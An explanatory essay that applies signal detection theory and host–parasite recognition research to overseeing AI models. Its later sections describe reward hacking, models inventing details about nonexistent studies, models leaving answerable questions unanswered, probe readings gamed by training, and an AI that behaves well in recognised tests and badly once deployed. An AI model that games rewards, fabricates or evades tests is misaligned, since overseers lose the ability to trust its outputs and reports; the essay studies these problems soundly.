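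In the 1980s, the sight of a cuckoo raised rejection of mimetic eggs from 4% to 39%, but in later years it made no detectable difference. The theory can explain this. Suppose a warbler is five times as likely to see a cuckoo at its nest when the nest contains a cuckoo egg as when it doesn't. If 24% of nests contain one, the sighting raises the probability to about 61%, which is enough to justify rejection in all three versions of the calculation above. If only 1% do, it raises the probability to about 5%. In later experiments at Wicken Fen, when cuckoos laid in about 5% of nests, seeing a cuckoo at their own nest had little effect on warblers unless they had also heard neighbours' alarm calls and seen a cuckoo on the neighbouring territory.

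Thorogood and Davies think flexible behaviour is a more likely explanation than evolution for the change in the Wicken Fen warblers between 1985 and 2012, though that was long enough for some genetic change. In their data, pairs were more likely to reject a non-mimetic egg if parasitism was more common when they laid, and the same relationship could explain differences between reed warbler populations across Europe. This evidence is correlational, and they could not easily test the same pair repeatedly because each display of a model cuckoo may make the birds more cautious.

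Species that share a parasite can also differ in strictness. *Continuous Variation Rather than Specialization in the Egg Phenotypes of Cuckoos* reports an experiment on reed warblers and great reed warblers in an area where cuckoos parasitize both. The mimetic egg was a real egg from another nest of the same species, and the non-mimetic one was a similar egg painted plain brown or blue. Great reed warblers rejected 13.6% of the mimetic eggs and 92.9% of the non-mimetic ones, while reed warblers rejected 3.6% and 61.8%. The great reed warblers were clearly stricter and may also have been slightly better at telling the eggs apart, although the 3.6% is one nest out of 28.

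### Stricter or more attentive

Birds may also change which eggs they reject after finding a parasite's egg in their own nest. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cuckoo Hosts Fine‐Tune Their Egg Rejection After Experiencing a Parasitism Event*, studied grey bushchats in Yunnan, China, which lay blue eggs, as do the cuckoos that use their nests. The researchers added a blue model egg to each of 18 nests, and only one pair rejected it. At 11 other nests, they first added a white egg from another species, waited for the bushchats to reject it, and then added the blue model. Six of these pairs rejected the blue model.

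Li and colleagues conclude that the white egg signalled a higher risk of parasitism and that the bushchats became stricter in response. But they also suggest that the bushchats inspected their nests more carefully after finding the white egg, which would change d′, not the threshold. To distinguish the two, researchers would need to know whether the bushchats also threw out more of their own eggs. Bushchats that received the white egg first were also further into incubation when they saw the blue one, so they had had more time to learn what their own eggs looked like. Only pairs that had rejected one egg received the second, and too few pairs accepted the white egg to provide a comparison.

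Similar results from other species make it less likely that the finding is an accident. Great reed warblers that had encountered an obviously foreign egg became more likely to reject a closer imitation, and brown-and-yellow marshbirds rejected mimetic cowbird eggs more often when the nest also contained non-mimetic ones. A reviewer who has just caught an obvious mistake in an AI model's work may likewise catch more of its subtle mistakes. To tell whether the reviewer had become more attentive or merely stricter, an organisation would have to check how much good work they now reject.

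A bird that accepts a foreign egg may still have recognised it. *Signal detection and optimal acceptance thresholds in avian brood parasite–host systems* (Ruiz-Raya and Soler, 2020) reviews studies that looked for signs of recognition other than rejection, mostly by filming nests. Some birds peck or touch a foreign egg, which they rarely do to their own, and then incubate it. The review lists 17 cases, some from the same study, and in 8 of them some birds seemed to recognise an egg they then accepted. Such a bird may accept the egg because parasites are rare or because the egg is too large or heavy to remove safely.

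### When mistakes have different costs

Northern fur seals offer a test of the prediction that animals should be stricter when an acceptance error does more harm. After each of the mother's feeding trips, she and her pup have to find each other among hundreds or thousands of other seals. A mother loses by feeding the wrong pup, whereas a pup gains from any female's milk. Liebert and Starks describe experiments with recorded calls in which mothers and pups could recognise each other, but pups responded to the wrong individual more often than mothers did.

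An animal's location matters as well, since an intruder can usually do more damage at the nest than elsewhere. In 1998 Starks and colleagues found that paper wasps' treatment of outsiders depends on context, as Reeve's model predicts. Argentine ants likewise attack outsiders much more often when nestmates or familiar ground indicate that the nest is close than when neither is present.

Within a group, how much an error harms an animal can depend on its rank. Liebert and Starks compare two species of mole rat that live in colonies where one pair does most of the breeding. Subordinate Damaraland mole rats do not breed in the colony they were born in, so an intruder of their own sex threatens them less than it threatens the dominant breeder, and they attack it less readily. Subordinate naked mole rats can inherit the breeding position and are more willing to attack. These comparisons are weaker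 evidence than the honeybee experiment because the species or individuals differ in more than how much an error harms them.

### How often the predictions hold

Scharf and colleagues looked for every paper that cited Reeve's 1989 models up to August 2019 and found 361. Only 45 derived a hypothesis directly from the models. The results agreed with the prediction in 79.5% of these, partly agreed in 11.4% and disagreed in 9.1%. Those percentages correspond to 35, 5 and 4 papers out of 44, so Scharf and colleagues seem to have left one paper out of the calculation.

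The tests cover many kinds of animals. Male swordtail fish ignore males that resemble females when those males are rare and females are common. Where venomous coral snakes are common, predators avoid even harmless scarlet kingsnakes that imitate them imperfectly, but they attack these kingsnakes where coral snakes are rare. Avoiding a kingsnake is a rejection error, since the predator passes up a safe meal. Hydractinia, a small colonial marine animal, becomes less willing to fuse with others when they are less likely to be kin and when parasitism does more harm.

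A success rate of four in five is encouraging for the theory, but the evidence is narrower than that rate suggests. Scharf and colleagues say their review is not a formal meta-analysis, because there were too few studies of each kind for quantitative tests. Counting papers gives a small study as much weight as a large one and does not show how big the effects were. Biologists may also be more likely to publish a test that agrees with a well-known model. About 77% of the papers tested the simplest guard model, and none tested the one for animals that search repeatedly for mates, so the predictions about searchers have much less support than those about guards.

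In 43.2% of the tests, the animals' cues shifted along with their thresholds, while in 40.9% only the threshold shifted. A change in acceptance is clear evidence of a threshold shift only if the cues stay the same, so the number of tests that provide such evidence may be closer to 18 than to 45.

Some apparent failures may have more to do with how researchers measured the response. Workers of two Brachyponera ant species seemed not to discriminate because they did not attack outsiders from the same population, but they touched outsiders with their antennae and shared food with them differently than with nestmates. In another study, a biologist clipped the wings of common waxbills to make feeding their young harder, expecting the parents to become choosier about which chicks they fed. Chicks whose mouths the biologist had coloured survived as well as the others. The clipped parents may have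 judged that they were unlikely to breed again and invested more in the chicks they had, in which case the experiment changed a different trade-off from the one intended.

Other failures are harder to explain. When researchers moved resin, which affects a colony's odour, between the hives of a stingless bee, one kind of error rose without the expected fall in the other. Acceptance varied so much between the six hives that an unknown factor may have been involved. The grey shrike-thrush, an Australian bird, has to distinguish the songs of its own species from imitations by lyrebirds. It was better at this when the lyrebird's other songs accompanied the imitation. Without them, it accepted more imitations. A more lenient threshold should also have led it to reject fewer genuine songs, but it did not. A change in d′ would fit that result better, since the lyrebird's other songs provided extra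 evidence about which species was singing.

The theory also assumes that animals reject whatever differs most from their template, but several bird species do not. Chalk-browed mockingbirds rejected eggs browner than their own but tended to accept bluer eggs, even when these differed just as much from their own. Ruiz-Raya and Soler cite similar findings for thrushes, great reed warblers and common redstarts. A bird with such a one-sided threshold can be exploited by any parasite whose eggs differ in the direction it tolerates. An overseer who distrusts clumsy work but never work that looks unusually polished would have the same weakness.

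The wasp *Polistes atrimandibularis* takes over the nests of a paper wasp, *Polistes biglumis*. Workers in a parasitised nest meet more outsiders, so they should become stricter about whom they accept. Instead, Lorenzi found that they made more acceptance errors and more rejection errors than workers in other nests. The parasite seems to have made its hosts worse at telling nestmates from outsiders, and the cause may be chemical.

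### How insects recognise nestmates

Most social insects recognise nestmates by cuticular hydrocarbons, waxy compounds on the surface of the body that an insect can detect by touching another with its antennae. Colonies of the same species mostly have the same compounds but in different proportions. *Distributed nestmate recognition in ants* (Esponda and Gordon, 2015) describes each insect's odour as a point in a space with one dimension for each compound. Nestmates' odours lie close together in this space, and an insect has to decide how far from them another insect's odour must be before it attacks.

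In some ants, workers pass these compounds to one another while grooming and sharing food, which gives the colony a common odour. Honeybees seem to work differently. Vernier, Krupp and colleagues (2019), in *The cuticular hydrocarbon profiles of honey bee workers develop via a socially-modulated*, returned young sister bees to their colony, collected some at different ages and measured 19 compounds on each. In the main colony, the total amount increased over the first 14 days and then levelled off. The mixture also changed, with one compound rising from about 3% of the total on the first day to 15% in bees old enough to forage. The activity of genes that help produce the compounds changed too. Vernier and colleagues conclude that each bee largely makes its own odour as it matures, and that conditions in the colony adjust the result.

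They also found that guards at an unrelated hive rejected only foragers. Younger sisters that had not yet developed the full odour could enter. This makes sense if guards react to an unfamiliar mixture of odours and a young bee carries too little of any mixture to seem unfamiliar. Esponda and Gordon cite evidence that ants are better at noticing a new compound than a missing one.

### Matching the odour, or having almost none

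A parasite of such a colony could pass as a nestmate through *chemical mimicry*, either by producing the host's compounds itself or by picking them up from the host or its nest. It could also carry so few compounds that the host has little to recognise, which biologists call *chemical insignificance*.

How well each method works should depend on how the host judges odours and where its own odour comes from. Picking up compounds through contact seems most likely to work in ants that already exchange them, and less likely in honeybees if each bee makes its own. Chemical insignificance should work against a host that notices unfamiliar compounds but not missing ones. The young honeybees show that having little odour can get an insect past guards, although they are not parasites and their lack of odour is normal at their age. In the theory's terms, mimicry moves the intruder's cue towards that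 of a nestmate. Insignificance gives the guard hardly any cue to judge, and a guard that admits everyone it has no reason to reject will admit the intruder. A human overseer can make the same mistake by approving a short or vague output because nothing in it is obviously wrong.

As Liebert and Starks explain, the queen of the parasitic *Polistes* wasp mimics the odour of the host species, but her offspring have an odour of their own. Host workers emerge on a nest that contains both kinds of young, and wasps appear to learn their colony's odour after they emerge. The workers may therefore learn a nestmate template that includes the parasite's odour, which would let her offspring gain acceptance without mimicking the host. This would explain why the workers accept more outsiders, and a template that no longer describes their own colony accurately could also lead them to reject more nestmates.

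Birds are vulnerable to the same thing. Many hosts learn what their own eggs look like, especially the first time they breed. Ruiz-Raya and Soler note that a young bird with a parasite's egg in its first clutch may learn to treat that egg as its own. Some hosts appear to update their template each time they breed, which gives them a chance to correct the error. This suggests that a reviewer of AI outputs who learns what good work looks like from examples that include undetected bad outputs could end up with a lower d′, and changing the reviewer's threshold would not repair it.

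### Recognition by many judges

So far, each animal has had one template and one threshold, but a colony can contain thousands of individuals. Biologists who put ants from different colonies together often get inconsistent results, with some ants attacking and others not, and have usually treated the variation as noise. Esponda and Gordon propose that it is part of how recognition works. In their model, every ant draws its own boundary between nestmates and outsiders based on the individuals it has met, so each ant recognises some outsiders and misses others. If a share *p* of a colony's ants would recognise a particular outsider, the chance that at least one of *n* ants does so is

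$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If *p* is 30%, a single ant misses the outsider 70% of the time, but ten ants together miss it only about 3% of the time. To be safe, an intruder would have to match many different boundaries at once, and no single ant has a complete description of the colony's odour for a parasite to copy.

Esponda and Gordon checked the model against experiments by Roulston and colleagues, who put Argentine ants together in different numbers. The model assumes that a fight starts only when each side contains an ant that recognises the other. If half of all ants would recognise the other colony, the model predicts fights in 25% of meetings between one ant and another, 50% of meetings between one ant and 25, and 94% of meetings between two groups of five. The last two predictions differ, even though both arrangements allow 25 pairings of ants, because a lone ant that fails to recognise one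 outsider will probably fail to recognise the other 24, whereas five ants make five different judgements. The observed fight rates followed the predicted order in all but two pairs of colonies.

The calculation assumes that the ants' judgements are independent, which Esponda and Gordon acknowledge is unlikely because ants doing the same job meet similar individuals. It also relies on ants almost never attacking nestmates by mistake. If each ant had a 1% chance of making that mistake, a group of ten would attack a nestmate almost 10% of the time. The honeybee guards in Sheffield rejected 26% of nestmates even before the robbing started, so letting any one guard reject an arrival would work poorly for them. Adding judges in this way lowers acceptance errors partly by making the group stricter, and it improves discrimination only if the judges differ more about outsiders than about nestmates.

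### Changing the cue or tolerating the parasite

A host that faces a good mimic can also change its own appearance. In birds, a foreign egg stands out when a female's own eggs all look alike, and parasites have more patterns to match when eggs differ from one female to another. Ruiz-Raya and Soler describe hosts that have evolved several types of egg, and parasites that have done the same in response. Parasites' eggs tend to match more closely where hosts are better at rejecting poor copies, so the hosts' strictness appears to have helped produce the good mimics.

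Evidence that uniform clutches help birds reject foreign eggs is mixed. Reed warblers and great reed warblers removed more non-mimetic eggs from nests where their own eggs varied less, but other studies found that variation within the clutch had less influence on rejection than biologists had expected.

Variety within a group can have the opposite effect to variety between groups. Liebert and Starks describe the ant *Pseudomyrmex pallidus*, in which some colonies have one queen and others have several. Workers from both kinds of colony could tell nestmates from outsiders, but those from colonies with several queens were less aggressive towards outsiders. Nestmates vary more when there are several queens, so the workers' template has to be broader and overlaps more with the odours of other colonies. Diversity therefore protects a host only if it is hard for outsiders to match and still lets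 nestmates recognise each other.

Whether the host or the parasite is ahead depends on the place and on how long the two species have lived together. Some North American forest birds came into contact with brown-headed cowbirds only recently, as people broke up the forests, and may accept cowbird eggs because they have not yet evolved a response. Reed warblers defend their nests more in areas with many cuckoos than in areas with none. A low rejection rate can therefore mean either that the host's defenses lag behind the parasite or that the host has little to defend against.

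Parasites can also make hosts more tolerant by retaliating when their eggs are rejected. Great spotted cuckoos destroy the clutches of magpies that remove their eggs, and magpies that have experienced this retaliation accept more cuckoo eggs in later nesting attempts. Prothonotary warblers respond similarly to brown-headed cowbirds. In both cases, rejection leads to greater losses, so the host's best threshold becomes more lenient even though the host can still recognise the egg. A tolerant host avoids retaliation by raising some of the parasite's young, whereas laying more distinctive eggs would raise d′ and allow the host to make fewer errors of both kinds.

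## Models in which the mimic adapts

The likelihood-ratio rule takes the mimics' cues as given. The threshold it recommends can be wrong if the mimics adapt to the judge, as cuckoos do over many generations and an AI model can do within a single training run.

The overseer with a β of 1 and a d′ of 2 has a best threshold of 1.00 and accepts 16% of bad outputs. If mimics can raise their cue by up to one standard deviation, and do so whenever that is enough to pass, the half of bad outputs that started above 0 will now pass. A threshold of 2 would bring acceptance errors back down to 16%, but the overseer would then reject half of all good outputs. The best threshold is now 1.5, at which the overseer accepts 31% of bad outputs and rejects 31% of good ones. To find this threshold, the overseer has to know how far mimics can raise their cue as well as how the cue is currently distributed.

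### A tug-of-war over recognition

Sheehan and Reeve (2020), in *Evolutionarily stable investments in recognition systems explain patterns of discrimination failure*, drop thresholds and cue distributions altogether. In their model, a judge, a desirable target and a mimic each invest effort in changing *p*, the probability that the judge chooses the target over the mimic. In a parasitised nest these would be the parent, its own chick and the parasite's chick. Effort can be anything costly that affects recognition, such as distinctive markings, sharper senses or a manipulative begging call. The probability depends on how much each side invests relative to the other:

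$$p = \frac{a + e_{\text{target}} + e_{\text{judge}}}{a + e_{\text{target}} + e_{\text{judge}} + e_{\text{mimic}}}$$

The *e*'s are the efforts, and *a* is a small positive constant. Each party gains Δ if it gets the outcome it prefers. The target and the mimic pay one unit for each unit of effort, while the judge pays the square of its effort, because improving senses that are already accurate becomes steeply more expensive. The payoffs, leaving out constants, are

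$$W_{\text{target}} = p\,\Delta_{\text{target}} - e_{\text{target}}, \quad W_{\text{mimic}} = (1-p)\,\Delta_{\text{mimic}} - e_{\text{mimic}}, \quad W_{\text{judge}} = p\,\Delta_{\text{judge}} - e_{\text{judge}}^2$$

At equilibrium, no party can do better by changing its own effort. Write *S* for the numerator of *p* and *T* for the denominator. A little more effort from the target or the judge raises *p* at the rate *e*<sub>mimic</sub>/*T*², and a little more from the mimic lowers it at the rate *S*/*T*². Setting each party's marginal gain equal to its marginal cost gives three conditions:

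$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{target}}\,e_{\text{mimic}}}{T^2} = 1, \qquad \frac{\Delta_{\text{mimic}}\,S}{T^2} = 1, \qquad \frac{\Delta_{\text{judge}}\,e_{\text{mimic}}}{T^2} = 2e_{\text{judge}}$$

The first two imply that *S*/*e*<sub>mimic</sub> equals Δ<sub>target</sub>/Δ<sub>mimic</sub>, and therefore

$$p = \frac{\Delta_{\text{target}}}{\Delta_{\text{target}} + \Delta_{\text{mimic}}}$$

The judge's stake does not appear. With *k* = Δ<sub>mimic</sub>/Δ<sub>target</sub>, the efforts are

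$$e_{\text{judge}} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{judge}}}{2\Delta_{\text{target}}}, \quad e_{\text{mimic}} = \frac{k\,\Delta_{\text{mimic}}}{(1+k)^2}, \quad e_{\text{target}} = \frac{k\,\Delta_{\text{target}}}{(1+k)^2} - \frac{\Delta_{\text{judge}}}{2\Delta_{\text{target}}} - a$$

The judge's whole effort appears again in the target's formula with a minus sign. Whatever the judge adds, the target saves.

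Suppose the target gains 6, the mimic 3 and the judge 2, and *a* is negligible. The mimic invests 0.67, the judge 0.17 and the target 1.17, so the judge chooses correctly two thirds of the time. If the judge's stake doubles to 4, its effort doubles to 0.33, the target's falls to 1.00 and *p* stays at two thirds. If the mimic's gain rises to 12 instead, the mimic invests 2.67, the other two together invest no more than before, and *p* falls to one third. (Sheehan and Reeve's printed formula for the mimic's effort has *k*² where the derivation gives *k*. In the first case it would halve the mimic's effort and make *p* 80%, which contradicts their own result for *p*.)

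Signal detection theory gives a rough way to convert *p* to d′. A judge who sees one good and one bad item and picks the better-looking one is right two thirds of the time if d′ is about 0.6. A *p* of one third corresponds to a d′ of about −0.6, which means that the mimic looks better, on average, than the genuine item.

The judge's stake has no effect on *p* only under certain conditions. The target has to be investing some effort, because otherwise it has none to cut. In the first example, the target's effort reaches zero when the judge's stake reaches 16, and above that the stake affects *p*. A numerical solution for a stake of 64 gives a *p* of about 84%. The target's cost also has to rise linearly with its effort. If it rose with the square of effort, as the judge's does, doubling the judge's stake from 2 to 4 would raise *p* from about 57% to 60%.

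Sheehan and Reeve also report that a judge with linear costs should invest an infinite amount if it has more at stake than the target. This doesn't follow from the first-order conditions. With linear costs, the judge and the target are interchangeable, so whichever has more at stake does all the investing. If that is the judge, it would choose correctly with probability Δ<sub>judge</sub>/(Δ<sub>judge</sub> + Δ<sub>mimic</sub>).

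How often each party takes part in such a contest also matters. A cowbird chick always grows up in a host's nest, but a host's chick meets a cowbird only if its nest is parasitised. Sheehan and Reeve therefore multiply each party's gain by its chance of being in a contest. If cowbirds use a quarter of nests and the gains are equal, *p* is 0.25/(0.25 + 1), or 20%. The same individual can also be a target in one contest and a mimic in another. A honeybee queen may mate with 20 males, in which case only about 5% of the workers that tend a larva are its full sisters. The larva would gain from revealing its parentage to its full sisters and hiding it from the other workers, which may be why workers don't seem to favour their full sisters.

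The model fits several such failures of recognition, but Sheehan and Reeve apply it to patterns biologists already knew, and they don't measure how much the mimics gain. Ordinary threshold theory also explains some of these cases, since a host that rarely meets parasites should be lenient. The model is more useful for showing that accuracy may depend on what the mimic stands to gain than for predicting how accurate a particular judge will be.

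### Announcing a rule that allows for faking

In the tug-of-war, all three parties choose their effort without seeing what the others choose. A bank or a university can instead fix its rule first and let applicants respond. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a *Stackelberg game*, in which one player commits to a move before the other responds. A Jury publishes a rule for accepting people, and a Contestant can then change their features at a cost. The paper's example is the number of books in a student's home, which predicts success at school. If a school admitted students on that basis, parents could buy books that nobody reads.

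The Contestant will make any change that wins acceptance and costs less than acceptance is worth. The Jury can therefore work out who would pass under each possible rule and choose the one that admits the right people after the faking. For a broad class of costs, including those where each state has a fixed cost regardless of how the Contestant reaches it, Hardt and colleagues prove that the best rule is a threshold on how much it costs to look as good as the Contestant does, raised to allow for the faking it will induce. For general costs, even closely approximating the best rule is computationally intractable unless P = NP. In tests on spam from a Brazilian social network, their method beat a standard classifier even when spammers gamed the rule only a little and the assumed costs were partly wrong.

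In the example at the start of this section, only the mimics could fake the cue. If good candidates can also raise their cue by one standard deviation, a threshold of 2 restores the original result, with 16% errors of each kind. The judge is as accurate as before, but the good candidates are worse off. About 34% of them started with cues between 1 and 2, so they would have passed the old threshold but now have to put effort into looking better.

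Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, define the *social burden* as the average effort qualified people would need to pass. In the model here, it rises from 0.08 to 0.40 standard deviations of extra cue. They prove that raising the threshold never reduces this burden, and that it improves the judge's accuracy only up to a point, after which accuracy falls. Using 301,536 American credit scores, they also show that the burden can be uneven. Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs, so if every extra point is equally hard to gain, a higher threshold widens the gap in burden between the two groups. In the version of the model where only the mimics adapt, because good candidates can't or won't fake, the share of good candidates that the judge rejects rises from 16% to 31%.

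Committing to a rule also means keeping it when the data seem to favor changing it. With the threshold at 1.5 and only mimics faking, the mimics that fake all end up at exactly 1.5. A judge who noticed this cluster could raise the threshold very slightly and reject all of it, while losing almost no good candidates, until the mimics moved up again. A judge who did this every time would end up with a threshold above 1.5 and make more errors overall.

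*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) shows that the same temptation affects how heavily a judge relies on a cue. The judge scores each person as a constant plus a weight *w* times the cue, and wants the score to match the person's true quality. People inflate the cue in proportion to *w*, but some are better at it than others, so a larger weight makes the cue a worse guide to quality. If everyone inflated it equally, the judge could subtract the inflation.

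In their worked example, quality and gaming ability are uncorrelated and have the same variance. If the judge corrects for the average inflation, the expected squared error is (1 − *w*)² + *w*⁴.

| How the judge chooses the weight | *w* | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the cue | 0 | 1.00 |
| Uses data from before anyone faked | 1 | 1.00 |
| Re-estimates after each response until nothing changes | 0.68 | 0.32 |
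| Commits in advance, allowing for the faking | 0.59 | 0.29 |

The naive judge does no better than one who ignores the cue. Re-estimating the weight removes most of the error, and committing to a lower weight removes a little more. A weight of 0.68 fits the data exactly, so lowering it slightly barely worsens the fit, but it reduces faking enough to make the cue noticeably more informative. However, once people have responded to the lower weight of 0.59, a new regression gives 0.74, and a judge who switches to that weight loses the benefit.

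Frankel and Kartik advise relying less on the cues that are easiest to fake, while Hardt and colleagues' rule requires a higher score. A judge can do both. Frankel and Kartik's advice can reverse, however, if the judge values the ability to game, as a university might if students who prepare well for tests also do well in courses. In their example, the judge should give the cue more than its re-estimated weight once gaming ability makes up more than about 38% of what the score should reflect. The advice can also reverse if the judge wants people to produce more of the cue.

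### The overseer as a breeder

A developer decides what a language model gains from an approved output, whereas nature fixes how much a cuckoo chick gains when a warbler feeds it. In this respect the developer is more like a breeder, who chooses which animals reproduce, than like a host. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes RLHF as a Stackelberg game in which the designer of the reward model moves first and the model in training responds, and compares reward hacking to a contractor exploiting a badly written contract. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) uses the same framing to design reward models and reports consistent improvements.

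The case for commitment is stronger for an overseer than for an animal. One warbler's restraint has almost no effect on how cuckoos evolve, so each warbler does best by responding to the cuckoos it faces. Frankel and Kartik make the same point about colleges, which would all gain if test scores counted for less but can't gain much by acting alone. A developer who trains a model on a fixed reward can gain by acting alone, because the model responds only to that reward. The developer can lose this advantage by repeatedly retraining the reward model to fit the latest outputs.

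A breeder can also change the mimic's incentives. Doubling the penalty on each unit of the mimic's effort would have the same effect on *p* as halving its gain. In the first example above, *p* would rise from 67% to 80%. The KL penalty works this way, but it applies to every change in behaviour, including real improvements.

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested how closely models follow the rewards on offer by training small language models against two reward models that were equally accurate on held-out comparisons. Neither reward model could check facts, but one favoured confident details and the other favoured displays of diligence. The researchers then asked the trained models about studies, laws and towns that don't exist. Models trained against the first reward model invented details in 97% to 100% of cases, compared with 17% to 30% for those trained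 against the second. However, the second group also left 67% to 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, usually explaining how to look up the answer instead. Neither reward model penalised or gave extra reward for agreeing with a user's wrong suggestion, and such agreement did not become more common.

The kind of mimic an overseer meets therefore depends on what the overseer rewards, to a degree not seen between warblers and their brood parasites. So knowing that two judges are equally accurate helps little in predicting which mimics each will produce.

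Wang and colleagues also checked a random share of outputs during training against a better measure of quality, the average score of two larger reward models, and penalized outputs that the first reward model had overrated. They varied how often they checked but kept the expected penalty constant, so a model checked a tenth as often faced a penalty ten times as large. If only expected gains mattered, as in the tug-of-war, all the checking schedules should have worked equally well. AI judges preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's 66.6% of the time with no checks, 67.2% with checks on 2% of outputs and 71.4% with checks on 20%.

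Rare large fines seem to make training erratic, because a few outputs dominate each update. Frequent checks also add more accurate scores to the training, which may explain part of the difference. Checking 5% of outputs without fines raised the preference rate by only 1.4 points, but Wang and colleagues did not run that comparison at 20%. The tug-of-war model's prediction that mimicry shrinks when it brings less benefit holds for breeders as well as hosts, but the idea that only the expected payoff matters may not hold for breeders.

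There was also weak evidence of the pile-up that a known threshold should cause. In one version, the researchers checked an output whenever the main reward model's score exceeded a second reward model's score by more than a fixed margin. About 3.7% more outputs than expected fell just below that margin, compared with 0.1% when the checks were random. The confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.2% to 7.6%, so the difference could be due to chance.

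### One model that produces good and bad outputs

In Sheehan and Reeve's model, the target and the mimic are different individuals with opposed interests. When the same language model writes both the right answers and the wrong ones, there is no separate target working to stand out that could cut its effort when the overseer works harder. The most surprising result of the tug-of-war therefore does not carry over. With no target, a mimic's gain of 3 and a judge's stake of 2, *p* is about 40%. Doubling the judge's stake to 4 raises it to about 49%. In this model, an overseer who invests more in judging gets better recognition, even though the mimic responds.

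A shared source can also make the cues of good and bad outputs change together. A wasp can carry only one odour at a time, and a model that training has made more confident may sound more confident whether it is right or wrong. If the cues of both kinds of output strengthen equally, d′ stays the same and the overseer only has to raise the threshold, as in the example where good and bad candidates could both fake. If the cues of bad outputs strengthen more, d′ falls. An overseer therefore needs to track both groups, because a rise in confidence among wrong answers doesn't by itself show that d′ has fallen.

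Unlike a cuckoo's egg, an AI model that imitates good work can also learn to do it. Much of the work on strategic classification assumes that people only fake, but *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) cites a 2019 model by Kleinberg and Raghavan in which they can also improve. Training seems to produce both faking and improvement. In Wang and colleagues' four main combinations of trained model and reward model, between 34% and 59% of the final gain in reward was matched by a gain on the better measure of quality. That measure is a pair of AI models, so the true share could be different. Frankel and Kartik's advice to rely less on a cue holds for the part of the gain that is faked, but where effort to raise the cue also improves the work, giving the cue less weight removes a reason to improve.

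Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, treat this as a problem of dividing limited effort among several kinds of quality, only some of which the evaluator measures. They assume that a model's behaviour follows partly the evaluator's weights and partly the developer's real priorities, and prove that the model then puts too little effort into whatever the evaluator does not measure. Suppose two qualities matter equally, the evaluator measures only one, and 80% of the model's behaviour follows the evaluator. If quality grows with the square root of effort, the model puts 96% of its effort into the measured quality, and total quality is 17% lower than with an even split.

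Wang and Huang argue that developers can predict such distortions before deployment, because they can calculate how a reward model responds to each quality. A warbler has no similar way to work out a cuckoo's incentives. But the calculation requires a list of the qualities that matter and their true weights, and an overseer is most likely to leave out qualities that are hard to observe. The list also grows quickly for agents that use tools, because it must cover how the tools work together as well as how each one works. Going from ten tools to twenty raises the number of pairs from 45 to 190.

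### Inspecting the model and hiding the tests

A developer can examine a model's internal activity, whereas a host has to judge an egg from the outside. In the theory's terms, internal activity is an additional cue that may separate good outputs from bad ones that look the same. Developers have begun to use simple versions of this cue, such as probes that detect a particular property in the activity, but more advanced methods remain experimental. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with experts to examine how AI systems may become harder to audit and monitor, so developers can't assume that the cue will stay available. Frankel and Kartik's result also applies to internal cues. If developers reward a model for what a probe shows, training may change the probe's readings without changing the model's behaviour. Cundy and Gleave studied this risk with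 lie detectors.

Keeping the rule secret is another possible defence. Hardt and colleagues doubt that secrecy is reliable, because information leaks and outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions. A model in training receives a score for every output, so it is well placed to learn the rule from those scores without being told it.

A developer can instead reveal the rule and hide which tasks are tests. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) models an AI that may want to act against the developer once deployed. If the AI can recognise a test, it behaves well there and badly afterwards, so the test is worthless. But the developer can run copies of the AI with identical memories on test tasks that look the same as the real one. The AI then has to behave well with the same probability *g* in tests and in deployment.

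Suppose the developer deploys the AI only if it behaves well in all *N* tests. Once deployed, the AI gains *R* by behaving badly and loses 1 by behaving well, and it gets nothing if the developer doesn't deploy it. Its expected payoff is

$$g^N\,[(1-g)R - g]$$

which is highest when *g* = *NR*/((*N* + 1)(*R* + 1)). If *R* is 1, such an AI passes a single test 25% of the time and three tests about 5% of the time. If *R* is 9, it has more reason to be patient. With ten tests it behaves well 82% of the time, passes all ten 13% of the time and, if deployed, still behaves badly in about one case in five. Hidden tests therefore expose some misaligned systems and make others behave better.

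A developer can filter out misaligned systems without committing to a deployment rule in advance, but it may need to commit to get the best possible behaviour from the systems it deploys. With commitment, enough tests can still filter out misaligned systems when the AI has imperfect clues about which tasks are real. This no longer holds if the AI can reliably tell tests from real tasks, so the result depends on how realistic the tests are.

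This model describes an AI that plans ahead, but a mimic need not plan. Hidden tests also help against mimics that don't plan, because training can't directly favour outputs that fool a set of tests if the scores never enter the reward. Training may still favour such outputs indirectly if the tests share a weakness with the reward model, or if developers keep whichever version of a model scores best on the tests.

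## How training on approval spreads the cues of good answers

Cuckoo eggs come to resemble a host's eggs because hosts throw out the ones that don't, which requires no intent from the cuckoo. Training on approval can similarly make the cues of good answers more common in a language model's outputs. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when this happens for one cue, agreement with the user. They study prompts in which the user signals a false belief, so an answer that agrees with that belief is a mimic.

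### Training as selection among answers

Before RLHF, a model gives each possible answer *y* to a prompt some probability, π<sub>base</sub>(*y*). Training then increases the expected reward, while the KL penalty keeps the model close to where it started. The best compromise between the two is

$$\pi_\gamma(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{\gamma r(y)}}{Z}$$

where *r*(*y*) is the answer's reward and γ is the strength of the training, which is greater when the KL penalty is weaker. *Z* is the average of *e*<sup>γ*r*</sup> over the base model's answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. (Shapira and colleagues write β for γ, but β already has another meaning here.) Real training only approximates this formula. It contains no aim of misleading anyone, since each answer becomes more or less likely according to its reward alone.

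Let *g*(*y*) measure any trait of an answer. Shapira and colleagues prove that the average of the trait changes by

$$\mathbb{E}_\gamma[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g] = \frac{\text{Cov}_{\text{base}}\!\left(g,\, e^{\gamma r}\right)}{Z}$$

A trait therefore spreads if it is over-represented among the highly rewarded answers that the model already gives. The formula has the same form as the Price equation in evolutionary biology, with *e*<sup>γ*r*</sup> in place of fitness. In the Price equation, the change in a trait under selection equals the trait's covariance with fitness, divided by average fitness. The formula has no counterpart to mutation, so it assigns zero probability to any answer that the base model would never give.

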